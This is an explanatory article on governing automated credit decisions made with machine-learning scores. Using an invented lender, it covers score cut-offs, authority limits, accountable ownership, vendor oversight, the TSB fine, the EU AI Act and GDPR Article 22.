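# Automated credit decisions with machine-learning scores: authority limits, evidence requirements, accountable owners and control testing

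## How a machine-learning score becomes a credit decision

An automated credit decision is one in which a lender's software grants, refuses, prices or limits a loan, often without a person reviewing the case. The decision relies on a score, which is a number that a model computes from the applicant's data to rank or estimate the risk of default. Lenders have used scores for decades. The two best-known general scores in the United States, FICO and VantageScore, run from 300 to 850, with higher numbers indicating lower risk. Many lenders also build their own.

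The newer element is machine learning, in which software finds the patterns that separate past borrowers who repaid from those who did not. US banks adopted it early for detecting fraud and more slowly for lending, according to FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026). FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, wrote the framework with a working group of banks. It reflects what large banks learned from building such models in house, so it is a good guide to practice but a less neutral source on the benefits.

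### One application from form to contract

An invented lender receives 10,000 applications a month for unsecured loans of €1,000 to €25,000. One applicant, Marta, asks for €9,000 over 48 months. All figures about the lender and its applicants are invented.

The applicant enters her income, her rent and her employer. The lender fetches her file from a credit bureau (a company that collects records of people's loans and repayments), reads three months of her bank transactions with her permission, checks her identity and looks for the usual signs of fraud. It finds that she has a net income of €2,600 a month, pays €310 a month on existing loans and has not missed a payment in two years.

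Ordinary code then turns these records into features, which are the model's inputs. Marta's features include the number of months since her last missed payment, the share of her card limits in use, and her instalments as a share of income (310 / 2,600, or 12%). People write this code, and if a mistake in it produces a wrong value, the model uses that value as if it were correct.

From the features the model computes a probability of default (PD), the estimated chance that a borrower fails to repay within a stated period. Many lenders take twelve months as the period. This one takes the whole term of the loan, which makes the later arithmetic easier. Marta's PD is 3.4%. The lender converts PDs to a score with a fixed formula:

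odds = (1 − PD) / PD

score = 600 + 20 × log₂(odds / 19)

A score of 600 means odds of 19 to 1 that the borrower repays, or a probability of default (PD) of 5%, and every additional 20 points doubles the odds. Marta scores 612.

The lender then applies its decision policy, the cut-offs and rules that turn a score and other facts into an outcome. Applicants at 600 or above pass, those below 580 fail, and those in between go to a person, a step called referral. FinRegLab gives a similar example, with automatic approval from 700, rejection below 600 and further analysis in between. Marta's score band carries an interest rate of 8.9% and a ceiling of €15,000. Her new instalment would be about €224, bringing her total to 21% of income, so she passes because the policy allows up to 35%.

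The last check is the loan amount. The lender lets its system carry out approvals of up to €10,000 on its own. Marta's loan is within that limit, so her contract goes out with the rate, the instalment and the total cost, without anyone having read her file. If the system had refused her, the notice would have included reason codes, which are short statements of the main factors behind the refusal. In an ordinary month, the system approves 4,500 applications this way, refuses 3,000 and refers 2,500. Of those referred, 1,500 have scores from 580 to 599.

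### Where the cut-off comes from

Nothing in the model produces the number 580. It comes from what the lender earns and loses. Suppose that a loan which the borrower repays earns €6 per €100 lent, after funding and running costs, and that a default loses €57. Lending pays on average when

(1 − PD) × 6 > PD × 57

which is to say when the odds of repayment exceed 57 / 6, or 9.5 to 1. That is a PD of 9.5% and a score of 580. If dearer funding cuts the earnings from €6 to €5, the break-even odds rise to 11.4 to 1 and the cut-off should move to about 585, although no applicant has become any riskier.

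The calculation also requires the PD to be accurate in absolute terms, which is harder than ranking applicants in the right order. FinRegLab notes that scoring systems supply relative rankings, while the actual likelihood of default changes with the economy. If a recession halved every applicant's odds of repaying, the invented lender's ranking could stay perfect, but an applicant at 580 would have a PD of 17% and the lender would lose money on loans near the cut-off.

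### Model, policy and authority

Marta's case involved a model that estimated a risk, a policy that attached consequences to the estimate, and the authority to put the result into effect. People often call all three "the algorithm" and then put controls in the wrong place.

If Marta asked for €14,000 and her score stayed at 612, the policy would still favour approval, because the amount is under her ceiling and her instalments would come to 25% of her income. But €14,000 is over the system's authority limit, which sets out the decisions it may put into effect without a person's approval. The system could only propose the loan, and a credit officer would have to approve it before it took effect, even though neither the estimate of her risk nor the rules for judging it had changed.

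An independent review that finds the model sound does not show that 580 was a sensible cut-off or that €10,000 was a sensible limit. According to FinRegLab, a lender that tests its scoring model in isolation will miss how far other rules and human judgement limit or override the model's effects.

Banks set limits on lending authority before they had computers. Where people make the lending decisions, the board approves the lending policy and delegates authority to commit the bank's money, in writing and level by level. At the invented lender, a junior credit officer may approve up to €10,000 and a senior officer up to €25,000, and only the credit committee may approve a loan that breaks a policy rule. These limits commonly apply to everything the borrower would owe after the new loan, so a junior officer can't approve a €20,000 loan by splitting it into two of €10,000. They can also restrict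 which products an officer may approve, and the bank can tighten them for an officer whose loans go bad. A junior officer must refer a €15,000 loan to someone with a higher limit, even after correctly judging it to be sound.

Automated authority copies this arrangement imperfectly. The software at the invented lender in effect has a junior officer's limit, but an officer who reads that a 23-year-old has spent thirty years with one employer will stop and ask, while the software stops only if somebody has written a check for it. An officer might also decide twenty applications in a day, whereas this system decides 7,500 in a month, so one mistake in a rule affects many people before anyone notices a pattern. Limits on officers developed mainly to protect the bank's money, which is at risk when an officer approves credit. An automated system also refuses people, and the lender has to decide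 separately whether the system may do that on its own.

### What boosted trees change

For a long time the usual model behind a credit score was logistic regression, often laid out as a scorecard. It adds up:

log-odds of default = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Each input x has one weight b, whatever values the other inputs take. When the weights are converted to points, the whole model fits on a page. For example, a missed payment in the last six months might subtract 25 points from every applicant's score. Developers use few inputs and try to avoid correlated ones, because overlap makes it uncertain which input is predictive. If one formula fits some groups badly, developers can split the applicants by hand and build a scorecard for each group. FinRegLab reports that most such models have fewer than a dozen segments.

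A boosted-tree model makes a prediction by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they missed a payment recently or are using more than half their card limit, and assigns a number to each final group. The software builds one tree, fits a second to the errors left by the first, and keeps adding trees to correct the remaining errors, perhaps several hundred times. XGBoost is a widely used program for this.

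Each question in a tree model comes after earlier ones, so the effect of an input depends on the others. In FinRegLab's example, a recent missed payment may indicate much less risk on a credit account the borrower rarely uses than on one in frequent use. The scorecard deducted 25 points in both cases, but a tree model might deduct 8 for the rarely used account and 40 for the frequently used one (invented numbers). A tree model can also follow a relationship that changes direction. For example, people who use a moderate share of their available credit may be safer than both people who are close to their limits and people who hardly borrow.

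Using more inputs, and letting the effect of each vary between applicants, makes the score more accurate but harder to control. More inputs mean more data feeds that can fail or go stale. A reviewer can no longer look up how much a missed payment lowers a score, because the amount varies between applicants, and tests have to cover combinations of inputs as well as single ones. The score is also harder to explain. In a scorecard, the largest deductions are the reasons for a low score. When the score is a sum of several hundred trees, someone has to choose a second method to divide it among the inputs, and that method needs checking too. Some lenders limit the problem by using shallow trees and fewer inputs, and call the result "inherently interpretable". Others combine milder limits with explanation tools applied afterwards. FinRegLab describes both approaches and cautions that even the constrained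 models can involve complex mathematics and need careful testing.

Using a machine-learning score can move rules from written policy into the model. Lenders that use logistic regression add policy rules to cover patterns the formula cannot express, and FinRegLab counts it as an advantage that machine-learning models may need fewer of these rules. This also seems to have a drawback for control, because a pattern spread over several hundred trees is not written down as a rule that anyone can read, test and object to.

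In the practice FinRegLab describes, developers train a bank underwriting model on a fixed set of past loans. The model does not keep learning while in use and stays the same until they release another, so at any moment someone can examine and approve a specific version.

### A good score and a wrong decision

Even if the lender's model is perfectly calibrated, so that 3.4% of applicants given a probability of default (PD) of 3.4% do default, the lender can still mishandle Marta's application.

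The credit bureau might return the file of another woman with the same name and birth date, who has missed two payments. The model computes a PD of 11.5%, which is correct for people with that file, and the score is 574. The system then refuses Marta based on the wrong person's file.

The cut-off can also be wrong even when the data is right. Suppose the lender adopts a new model that scores applicants 20 points lower at every level of risk, and nobody updates the policy. Marta's PD is still 3.4%, but she now scores 592 and has to wait for a manual review. The refusal line of 580 now corresponds to a PD of 5% instead of 9.5%. The lender therefore automatically refuses the 1,500 applicants a month it meant to refer, although by its own calculations most of them would be worth lending to.

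Finally, the lender might use the score for a product it wasn't built for. Suppose it launches a revolving credit line and keeps the same model and cut-offs. People draw most heavily on a credit line when they are in financial trouble, so customers who score 612 might default on it at a rate of 8%. If the line earns €5 per €100 from a customer who repays and loses €75 on a default, the break-even PD is 6.25%. The lender would then lose about €1.40 per €100 on customers like Marta, even if the model still ranks customers in the right order.

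A statistician who re-tested the model on past instalment loans would find no fault in any of this. FinRegLab traces model risk to fundamental errors in the model and to incorrect use of it, and warns that even a sound model may pose high risk outside its intended environment. A lender that works only on the model's accuracy addresses only the first of these sources.

### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

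The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets duties according to a system's purpose. Its list of high-risk uses (Annex III) includes, in point 5(b), systems meant to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score. High-risk systems are lawful but must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new date is fixed and does not depend on when technical standards are ready.

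The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address the scope of point 5(b). In the Commission's view, human involvement does not affect whether a system's purpose falls under the annex, so the invented lender's system would still be high-risk if a clerk confirmed each result. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not those that profile people, and scoring someone on their income and payment history is almost certainly profiling.

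A system that only sets prices falls outside point 5(b), even if it uses data from a credit score, but one that assesses creditworthiness and sets the price in a single integrated process falls inside. The Commission also wants to treat several systems as one where their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision, so that nobody avoids the rules by splitting a system up. A lender that moved its pricing into a separate system could cite the exclusion for pricing, but its system might still be covered because of the joint outputs. A system whose main purpose is fraud detection is outside, even if its output later feeds the credit assessment. So are systems for special loans "such as leisure/travel loans", which the Commission does not regard as essential services. This last exclusion does not help the invented lender, because it lends for any purpose, and a system that serves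 both special and other loans is high-risk.

These guidelines are not final. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor and therefore a weak source, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final text by the end of the year. On 12 November, Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still referred to a draft, and no final version had been found by early December. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says the guidelines are not binding, but it expects national authorities to follow them.

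Systems in service before 2 December 2027 come under the high-risk duties only if their design changes significantly after that date. This exemption will probably be short for a lender that redevelops its model every year or two. The Commission's draft refers to the definition of a material change in the EU's bank capital rules as a guide to what counts as significant in credit scoring.

### The main rules and their dates

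The invented lender works in euros and is subject to EU law. A US lender faces different rules and guidance, two of which changed in 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators, replaced 2011 guidance on how banks should manage models. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that the CFPB removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, which implements the US law against discrimination in lending. The test covered policies that are neutral on their face but fall harder on a protected group. Two lawsuits contest the change. In the earlier one, the plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, and written argument runs to 12 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*, so lenders have to work under the amended text for now.

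| Rule | What it governs in the decision chain | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US guidance on model risk management | How banks develop, check and oversee models | In place since 17 April 2026; the Federal Reserve expects it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| US Regulation B | Discrimination in lending; reasons for refusal | Amended text in effect since 21 July 2026; two lawsuits pending |
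| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Assessment of whether a consumer can repay; the consumer's rights when the assessment is automated | Applies since 20 November 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Annex III, point 5(b) | Systems that score natural persons or evaluate their creditworthiness | High-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 |
| European Commission guidelines on high-risk classification | Which systems fall under point 5(b) | Draft of 19 May 2026, not binding; no final version known |

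## Naming the person who answers for the decisions

Whichever rules a lender is under, someone inside it has to answer for its system's decisions. At the invented lender, five groups each handle part of a decision, and the lender can make wrong decisions even when all five do their work correctly. The data team maintains the feeds from the credit bureau and the banks, the developers maintain the model, the credit policy team sets the cut-offs, software engineers write the code that connects everything, and an outside vendor runs the identity and fraud checks.

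The new model's lower scores no longer fit the old cut-offs, so 1,500 people a month get a refusal instead of a referral. If credit officers would have lent to 1,000 of them, at an average of €8,000 and a probability of default (PD) of 7%, each €100 would have earned 0.93 × 6 − 0.07 × 57, or €1.59, on the lender's own figures. The lender therefore forgoes about €127,000 a month. Yet any team that receives a complaint can truthfully answer that its own part works. The developers can show that the new model ranks applicants better than the old one did. The policy team can point to the meeting at which the credit committee approved a refusal line of 580. The engineers installed the right version, and every feed arrived on time.

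The lender therefore needs an accountable owner, a named person who answers for the workflow and has the power to restrict or stop it. If a department such as Credit Risk owns the workflow, each of its forty employees can assume that a colleague is looking into the missing referrals, and none of them has the authority to instruct the engineers. A committee can approve a release, but it meets once a month, and an officer who notices on a Friday afternoon that the system is refusing every self-employed applicant needs to call someone who can stop it.

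*AI in UK Financial Services* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers, found that some firms had started using AI tools before deciding who would govern them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate them or challenge decisions, and adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability. The finding is based on examples, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

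Guidance on models can also leave some decision rules without an owner. The Federal Reserve defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories, and it excludes rule-based software without such a theory. The invented lender's scoring model clearly meets that definition, but a lender could easily conclude that the cut-off of 580 and the authority limit of €10,000 do not. Its list of models would then name an owner for the model that produced Marta's PD, but no owner for the rules that used it to approve her loan.

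### Who decides, who checks and who can stop the system

The invented lender divides the work among six roles.

| Role | Decides | Checks | Can stop the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable owner | Whether a new model, cut-off or data source goes live | That every open fault has a person and a date for its repair | Yes, all of it or any part; nobody else may restart it |
| Developer | How to build the model, within the lender's standards | The model's performance, before handing it over | No, but must report a serious fault to the owner the same day |
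| Independent validator | Whether the model is fit for its stated use | The developer's data, methods and tests | Can block a release, but not halt a live system |
| Operations | How to staff and order the queue of referred cases | Each day, that feeds arrive and volumes look normal | Yes; the manager on duty switches to manual handling, then calls the owner |
| Compliance | Whether the policy and the notices to applicants meet the law | Complaints and a sample of refusals | Yes, for refusals or terms it considers unlawful |
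| Internal audit | What to examine, and when | Whether the other five do their work | No; it reports to the board |

Much of this follows *Model risk management principles for banks*, published by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of banks. The PRA expects a bank to record an owner, users and developers for every model. The owner is responsible for monitoring the model's performance, getting it validated and keeping its entry in the bank's list of models accurate. The users are responsible for using it as intended and with its known limitations in mind, and the developers for building and testing it to the bank's standards.

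It isn't obvious which of these people should notice that 580 is no longer the right cutoff. The model's owner can say the model performs well, and its users can say they are using it as intended, to score loan applicants. The invented lender avoids this argument by making one person responsible for the model, the policy, the limits and the data.

A validator examines the model itself. According to the Federal Reserve, internal audit assesses whether the bank's process for managing models is rigorous and whether staff follow it, generally without repeating the validator's work. The Federal Reserve also expects whoever challenges a model to have expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get things changed. If a validator reports to the head of model development, that manager can suppress the validator's findings, however expert the validator is.

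Three roles can stop the live system, but only one can restart it. The lender chose this arrangement because an unnecessary stop does much less harm than a delayed one. The system decides about 360 cases on a working day, so if the operations manager stops it unnecessarily, a few hundred people get their answer late. If she hesitates when something is wrong, the lender might send well over a hundred unjustified refusals before the next morning. The FCA also wants functions such as compliance and risk to have the authority to intervene, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026).

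The head of lending has the power to be the owner, but often has a sales target that approving more loans helps to meet. The head of data science understands the model but usually can't change the credit policy. A chief risk officer is senior enough, but at many lenders the validators report to that officer, who would then be checking her own decisions. The invented lender chose its chief credit officer. Her bonus does not depend on loan volume, and the validator reports to the chief risk officer, not to her.

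### The powers an owner needs

A named owner can do little more than ask other people to act unless the lender gives her five powers.

She must be able to refuse a release, even if the lender has announced the date and the sales team has built a campaign around it. At the invented lender, only the board can overrule her, and it must do so in writing so that it is clear who took the risk.

The accountable owner must also be able to lower the system's limits on her own authority at any hour. If fraud rises among larger loans, she can cut the largest loan the system may approve from €10,000 to €5,000 the same evening. She cannot raise it above the figure the board has set.

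A lender can easily give the owner the power to switch to manual handling, but the owner may not have enough staff to use it. A credit officer who decides 20 applications a day, 21 days a month, gets through 420, so the lender's 2,500 monthly referrals occupy about six officers. Handling all 10,000 monthly applications manually would take 24. With only six, the backlog would grow by about 360 cases every working day, and within a week the owner would be under heavy pressure to turn the system back on. The owner therefore needs trained staff to borrow from other departments, or the right to close the online application form for a while. The owner also needs software that can stop one part of the workflow, such as refusals, while the rest carries on.

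Her fourth power is to obtain records, including logs that a vendor holds, without permission from the team whose work she is investigating.

Finally, she needs money for repairs. Suppose correcting the mismatch between the new model and the old cut-off costs €40,000 in engineering and testing. If she has to wait three months for the next budget round, the lender forgoes about €380,000. The invented lender lets her spend up to €150,000 on any one repair without further approval.

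### How firmly regulators require a name

In the United States the requirement is weak. The Federal Reserve says that managing model risk benefits from clear roles and "well-defined accountability", and that sound practice identifies the individuals responsible for the main activities, from development through validation to monitoring. A bank could follow this by naming a different person for each activity and no one responsible for them all. The guidance is also not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, but they may act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or unsafe practices.

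The UK has stricter general rules about naming responsible individuals. Under its senior-managers regime, which began for banks in 2016, a bank must assign certain responsibilities listed in the PRA's rules to individual senior managers. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities and must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with the rules. The regulators can fine them personally if they don't.

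The PRA expects a bank to make one or more of these senior managers responsible for its whole system of model risk management, and to write this into their statements. It wants this role to go to the most senior person responsible for the risks from the bank's models. *PS6/23* (2023), the PRA's reply to comments on a draft, reported that banks thought the chief risk officer was the most likely choice. Some worried that the draft made this person responsible both for running models and for checking them. The PRA answered that the role is additional to the duties of the business and control functions and does not replace them. The senior manager may delegate tasks but remains accountable.

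These expectations took effect in May 2024 and apply only to firms with the PRA's approval to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. Smaller banks also have to manage model risk, but the PRA has not applied this statement to them. The senior manager the statement describes answers for how the bank manages models in general, and may know little about any one lending workflow.

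The FCA's recent work is closer to what the invented lender needs. Mondaq reports that the FCA considers it good practice for individual senior managers to be accountable for AI in their own business areas and to own its risks from the design stage. They need not know every technical detail, but they must understand the AI well enough to oversee and challenge it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) stresses that the FCA's examples create no new requirements and do not prescribe a single way to organise the work.

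The House of Commons Treasury Committee had asked the FCA for firmer, practical guidance by the end of 2026 on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). The FCA's Mills Review, on AI in retail finance, then left the senior-managers regime unchanged, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026). Senior managers in the UK therefore know that they must take reasonable steps and have some examples to go by, but they still have to judge how much checking of a credit model is enough.

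The fictional lender is not subject to the US guidance or the UK regime, but it borrows the UK's written statement of responsibilities because a vague arrangement is hard to hide once it is written down.

### When the score comes from a vendor

Many lenders buy their scores from vendors. If the invented lender did so and a fault in the vendor's model led to wrong refusals, the lender would still answer for them. The PRA holds a bank's board and senior management ultimately responsible for model risk, even when the bank outsources. The FCA takes the same view of AI systems in general, whether a firm builds or buys them, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. The vendor may agree in the contract to cover the lender's losses, but the lender still owes the applicant a proper decision.

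Firms often buy the AI systems that matter most to them. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, third parties supplied 39% of AI systems and 53% of those firms rated highly material, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). These figures are weak evidence about credit scores in particular, because more than half of the systems were generative AI. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that most of the detailed findings come from 105 firms and do not describe the whole sector.

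The PRA says a bank that has bought a model should satisfy itself that the model has passed validation to the bank's own standards, verify that the vendor's data and assumptions are relevant, and validate its own use of the product. The bank should then monitor the model against its own results. When the invented lender checks the vendor's data, it might find that the vendor built its score on credit-card customers, who borrow and repay differently from people with instalment loans. To monitor the model, the lender would compare the vendor's predictions with the defaults on its own loans, which it can do without seeing the vendor's code.

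Vendors often keep their methods secret. The PRA accepts that they don't have to disclose proprietary information, but it still expects a bank to have enough documentation to validate its use of the model. The Federal Reserve says its principles apply to bought models even when the vendor withholds the code, data or method. If a vendor won't provide enough documentation for validation, the owner has no sound basis for approving the release and should refuse it.

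The vendor contract has to preserve the owner's five powers. She can refuse a new version only if the vendor tells the lender about it in advance and lets the lender keep using the old one during testing. These terms can be hard to get. At the Artificial Intelligence Consortium (2026), a UK forum on AI in finance, members discussed how little control firms may have over vendors' updates, which often arrive at short notice. Mondaq reports that the FCA recommends firms consider negotiating a right to advance notice of updates.

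The lender should keep its cut-offs and limits in its own software so that it can change cut-offs or lower limits without asking the vendor's help desk. Its officers need access to the credit file and bank transactions even when the vendor's service is down, so that they can handle cases manually. The owner needs the vendor to send a version number and the main factors with every score for her records, keep the inputs for an agreed period, and hold its own suppliers to the same duties. The contract should set a deadline for correcting faults and specify who pays.

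The lender also needs to be able to leave the vendor. The contract can require the vendor to keep the service running while the lender installs a replacement, but the lender still has to test the switch. Lewis Silkin reports that firms rated many of their relationships with cloud providers as highly critical and hard to replace, and that only a minority had tested their exit plans.

### The fine on TSB's former chief information officer

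In 2023 the PRA fined a senior manager personally over a technology failure that involved a supplier. The case did not concern credit decisions. TSB, a UK retail bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved to a new IT platform over a weekend in April 2018. The data arrived safely, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did branch technology. The bank did not return to normal until December. TSB paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to the PRA.

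The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) explains why it fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer at the time. His statement of responsibilities put him in charge of designing and managing the move. He was also responsible for the relationship with SABIS, the IT companies of TSB's Spanish parent, which built and operated the platform. In TSB's risk register, he owned the risk that the move would make the bank's services unstable.

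Some services that had moved to the platform earlier had run into problems, but Abarca did not ensure that TSB formally reassessed whether SABIS was capable of the job. About two weeks before the main move, SABIS sent a letter expressing confidence that the platform was ready. Some tests were still unfinished, and the letter relied on confirmations from SABIS's own suppliers, several of which were hedged or still to come. The PRA judged that the confirmations were partly "statements of good intention or expectation" rather than statements of fact. Abarca assured the board that SABIS was ready, but he did not attach the letter and had not verified whether SABIS had critically assessed what its suppliers told it.

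The PRA fined him £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he settled early. It found that he had failed to take reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised its supplier properly, and it considered his conduct outside the range of reasonable responses for someone in his position. It did not treat the platform's failure as a breach in itself, or accuse him of causing the technical problems, which came largely from faults in configuration, capacity and coding.

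The owner of a credit workflow could easily receive a similar letter. A vendor might write that it is confident its new score will work well for the lender's customers, which is an expectation. A statement of fact would be that the vendor ran the score on 50,000 of the lender's past loans and borrowers in each score band defaulted at close to the predicted rate. An owner who gives her board a letter stating only the vendor's expectation as proof of readiness is making much the same mistake. It is less certain how a regulator would treat her, because Abarca settled, so no tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning, and the rules he broke concerned outsourcing.

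### Does naming an owner create a scapegoat?

A serious objection to naming one owner is that it protects everybody else. The owner did not write the model and cannot trace how the model's several hundred trees produce a PD. She also depends on a credit bureau and a vendor that she does not manage. If the system wrongly refuses 1,500 people, the developers, the policy team, the engineers and the executives who pressed for an early release have all contributed. Yet the lender can dismiss the owner, announce that it has dealt with the matter, and leave her successor with the same system.

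HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports firms' argument to the regulator that holding senior managers accountable for AI systems they do not fully understand is unduly burdensome. The FCA replied that it is reasonable to expect some understanding from them. This answers the objection about understanding, but a manager may understand a system very well and still be unable to change it.

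A lender may hold someone accountable only for what it has given them the power to control. The TSB case is consistent with this. The PRA notes that Abarca was instrumental in postponing the move from its original date in November 2017, so he had influence over its timing. It faulted him for not doing things he could have done, such as questioning the supplier's letter. The PRA and the FCA also fined TSB itself a total of £48.65 million, about 600 times what he paid.

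This reply only partly answers the objection. Regulators judge what was reasonable after they know how things turned out. An owner may also have formal authority that she dares not use, because the last person who delayed a profitable release lost a promotion over it. But leaving the post empty would not help the 1,500 applicants. The lender would again have five teams, each with its own work in order, and no one answerable for the decisions.

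The lender can write down, next to each of the owner's duties, the power she needs to carry it out. If it expects her to handle cases manually when the system fails, it has to provide the officers to do it. If it won't, she should tell the board in writing, and the board must then either supply the officers or accept the risk as its own. The lender should also record each time she refuses a release or lowers a limit. If that record is still empty after three years of frequent changes, the board should ask whether she feels free to use her powers.

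### The invented lender's ownership statement

The statement fits on one page. The owner signs it, and so does the chair of the board, because it commits the board to supporting the owner. The names and figures are invented.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Owner | Ilse Brandt, chief credit officer. Her deputy is Tomas Reyes, head of credit policy. Staff can reach one of them whenever the system is deciding cases. |
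| What I own | Every automated approval, refusal, price, credit limit and referral for unsecured loans of €1,000 to €25,000, together with the data, model, decision policy, software and suppliers behind it. |
| What I answer for | The system decides only what the board allows it to decide. I know its main weaknesses and have told the board about them. Every serious fault has a person and a date for its repair. Before I rely on a supplier's assurance, I see the evidence for it. |
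| What I may do alone and at once | Refuse a release. Lower any limit. Switch all or part of the workflow to manual handling, with up to 18 trained officers from other departments, or close the application form. Obtain any record, including a supplier's, within one working day. Spend up to €150,000 on a repair. |
| What I may not do | Raise a limit above the board's figure. Release a model that the validator has blocked. Restart anything that compliance has stopped until compliance agrees. |
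| What I do not answer for | The amount of credit risk the board chooses to take. Facts that a colleague or supplier hid from me despite reasonable checks. Any duty for which I have told the board in writing that I lack the means, from the date of that notice until the board provides them. |
| Who can overrule me | Only the board, in writing and with its reasons. |
| Reporting | Monthly to the board: faults, stops, changes to limits, releases refused and repairs overdue. I report a serious fault the same day. |
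| If nobody holds this post | The system stops deciding and refers every case until the board appoints someone. |
| Validity | Twelve months from signature, or until I leave the post or the workflow changes materially, if that is sooner. |
| Signed | Ilse Brandt, owner; the chair of the board |

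## Setting and enforcing the limits of the system's authority

Ilse Brandt is accountable for a system that may make only the decisions the board allows. The board therefore has to specify those decisions in writing, and the lender has to build software that enforces the limits. In the EU, the law restricts what the board can allow.

### How far EU law lets a system decide alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, sets the outer limit on the system's authority. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Approvals seem to fall under the rule too, because a loan contract has legal effects.

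A lender may still automate such a decision if it is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it and sets safeguards, or if the applicant has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let applicants have a person intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made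 the decisions.

The CJEU held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The judges were also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's step counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank generally could not because it lacked the information. They described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a lender without a valid exception breaks the law even if no applicant complains.

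If a lender buys a score and refuses nearly everyone below a certain cutoff, the vendor's scoring may therefore need its own exception. The German court doubted that German law provided one, because it regulates the use of scores but not their creation.

The judgment also makes a human signature a weak defence. Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the result depends on a factual finding about how often a low score led to refusal. If credit officers at the invented lender confirmed 98% of the refusals their system proposed, after reviewing each for 90 seconds, the lender would struggle to show that the officers had decided anything. A court might not extend the SCHUFA reasoning that far, because part of it concerned a gap in legal protection when one company holds the score and another makes the decision, and here the lender does both. But a lender that adds a signature only to avoid Article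 22 is taking a considerable risk.

The invented lender needs an exception for its 7,500 automatic decisions a month. The contract exception is the obvious one, but it applies only if automated decisions are necessary for the contract. The lender could decide all 10,000 applications manually with 24 credit officers, so a regulator might say that automation is cheaper and faster but not necessary. The lender therefore also asks applicants for explicit consent and sends anyone who declines to an officer.

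Article 22 also bars a lender from basing an automated decision on data about matters such as health, religion or trade-union membership, unless it has explicit consent or relies on a law serving a substantial public interest. It needs suitable safeguards in either case. Three months of Marta's bank transactions could include union dues or payments to a clinic, so the lender's code removes such payments before it calculates any features.

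### The proposal to amend Article 22

In the package of proposals that delayed the AI Act's duties, the European Commission also wanted to change the test of necessity in Article 22 of the GDPR. According to Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, necessity could then depend on how a company has designed its service, so a company could justify automation because its business model relies on it. This is a critic's reading, as she works for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a campaign group that opposes much of the package. If she is right, the change would remove the weakness in the invented lender's argument.

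In February 2026, the EU's data protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), asked for clarification of the proposed change to the structure of Article 22. They want to keep the prohibition in principle, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. The Council, which represents the member states, then seems to have dropped the change from its first compromise text, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

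The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and the summary in Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) lists no change to Article 22. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will begin only after its members agree their own position. A lender that sets its limits in December 2026 should therefore work from the existing text of Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment.

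### Four levels of authority

The board can decide, within the law, how much authority to give the system. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, distinguishes four levels: assist, recommend, act with approval and act autonomously. The paper is about agents built on large language models, but the levels apply equally well to a credit score.

When the invented lender's system assists, it collects Marta's credit file and bank data, and an officer does everything else. When it recommends, it also proposes a decision and terms, and the officer compares them with her own reading of the file. When it acts with approval, as it would for a €14,000 loan, it prepares the contract and sends it once an officer agrees. When it acts alone, as it would for a €9,000 loan, it sends the contract without anyone's approval.

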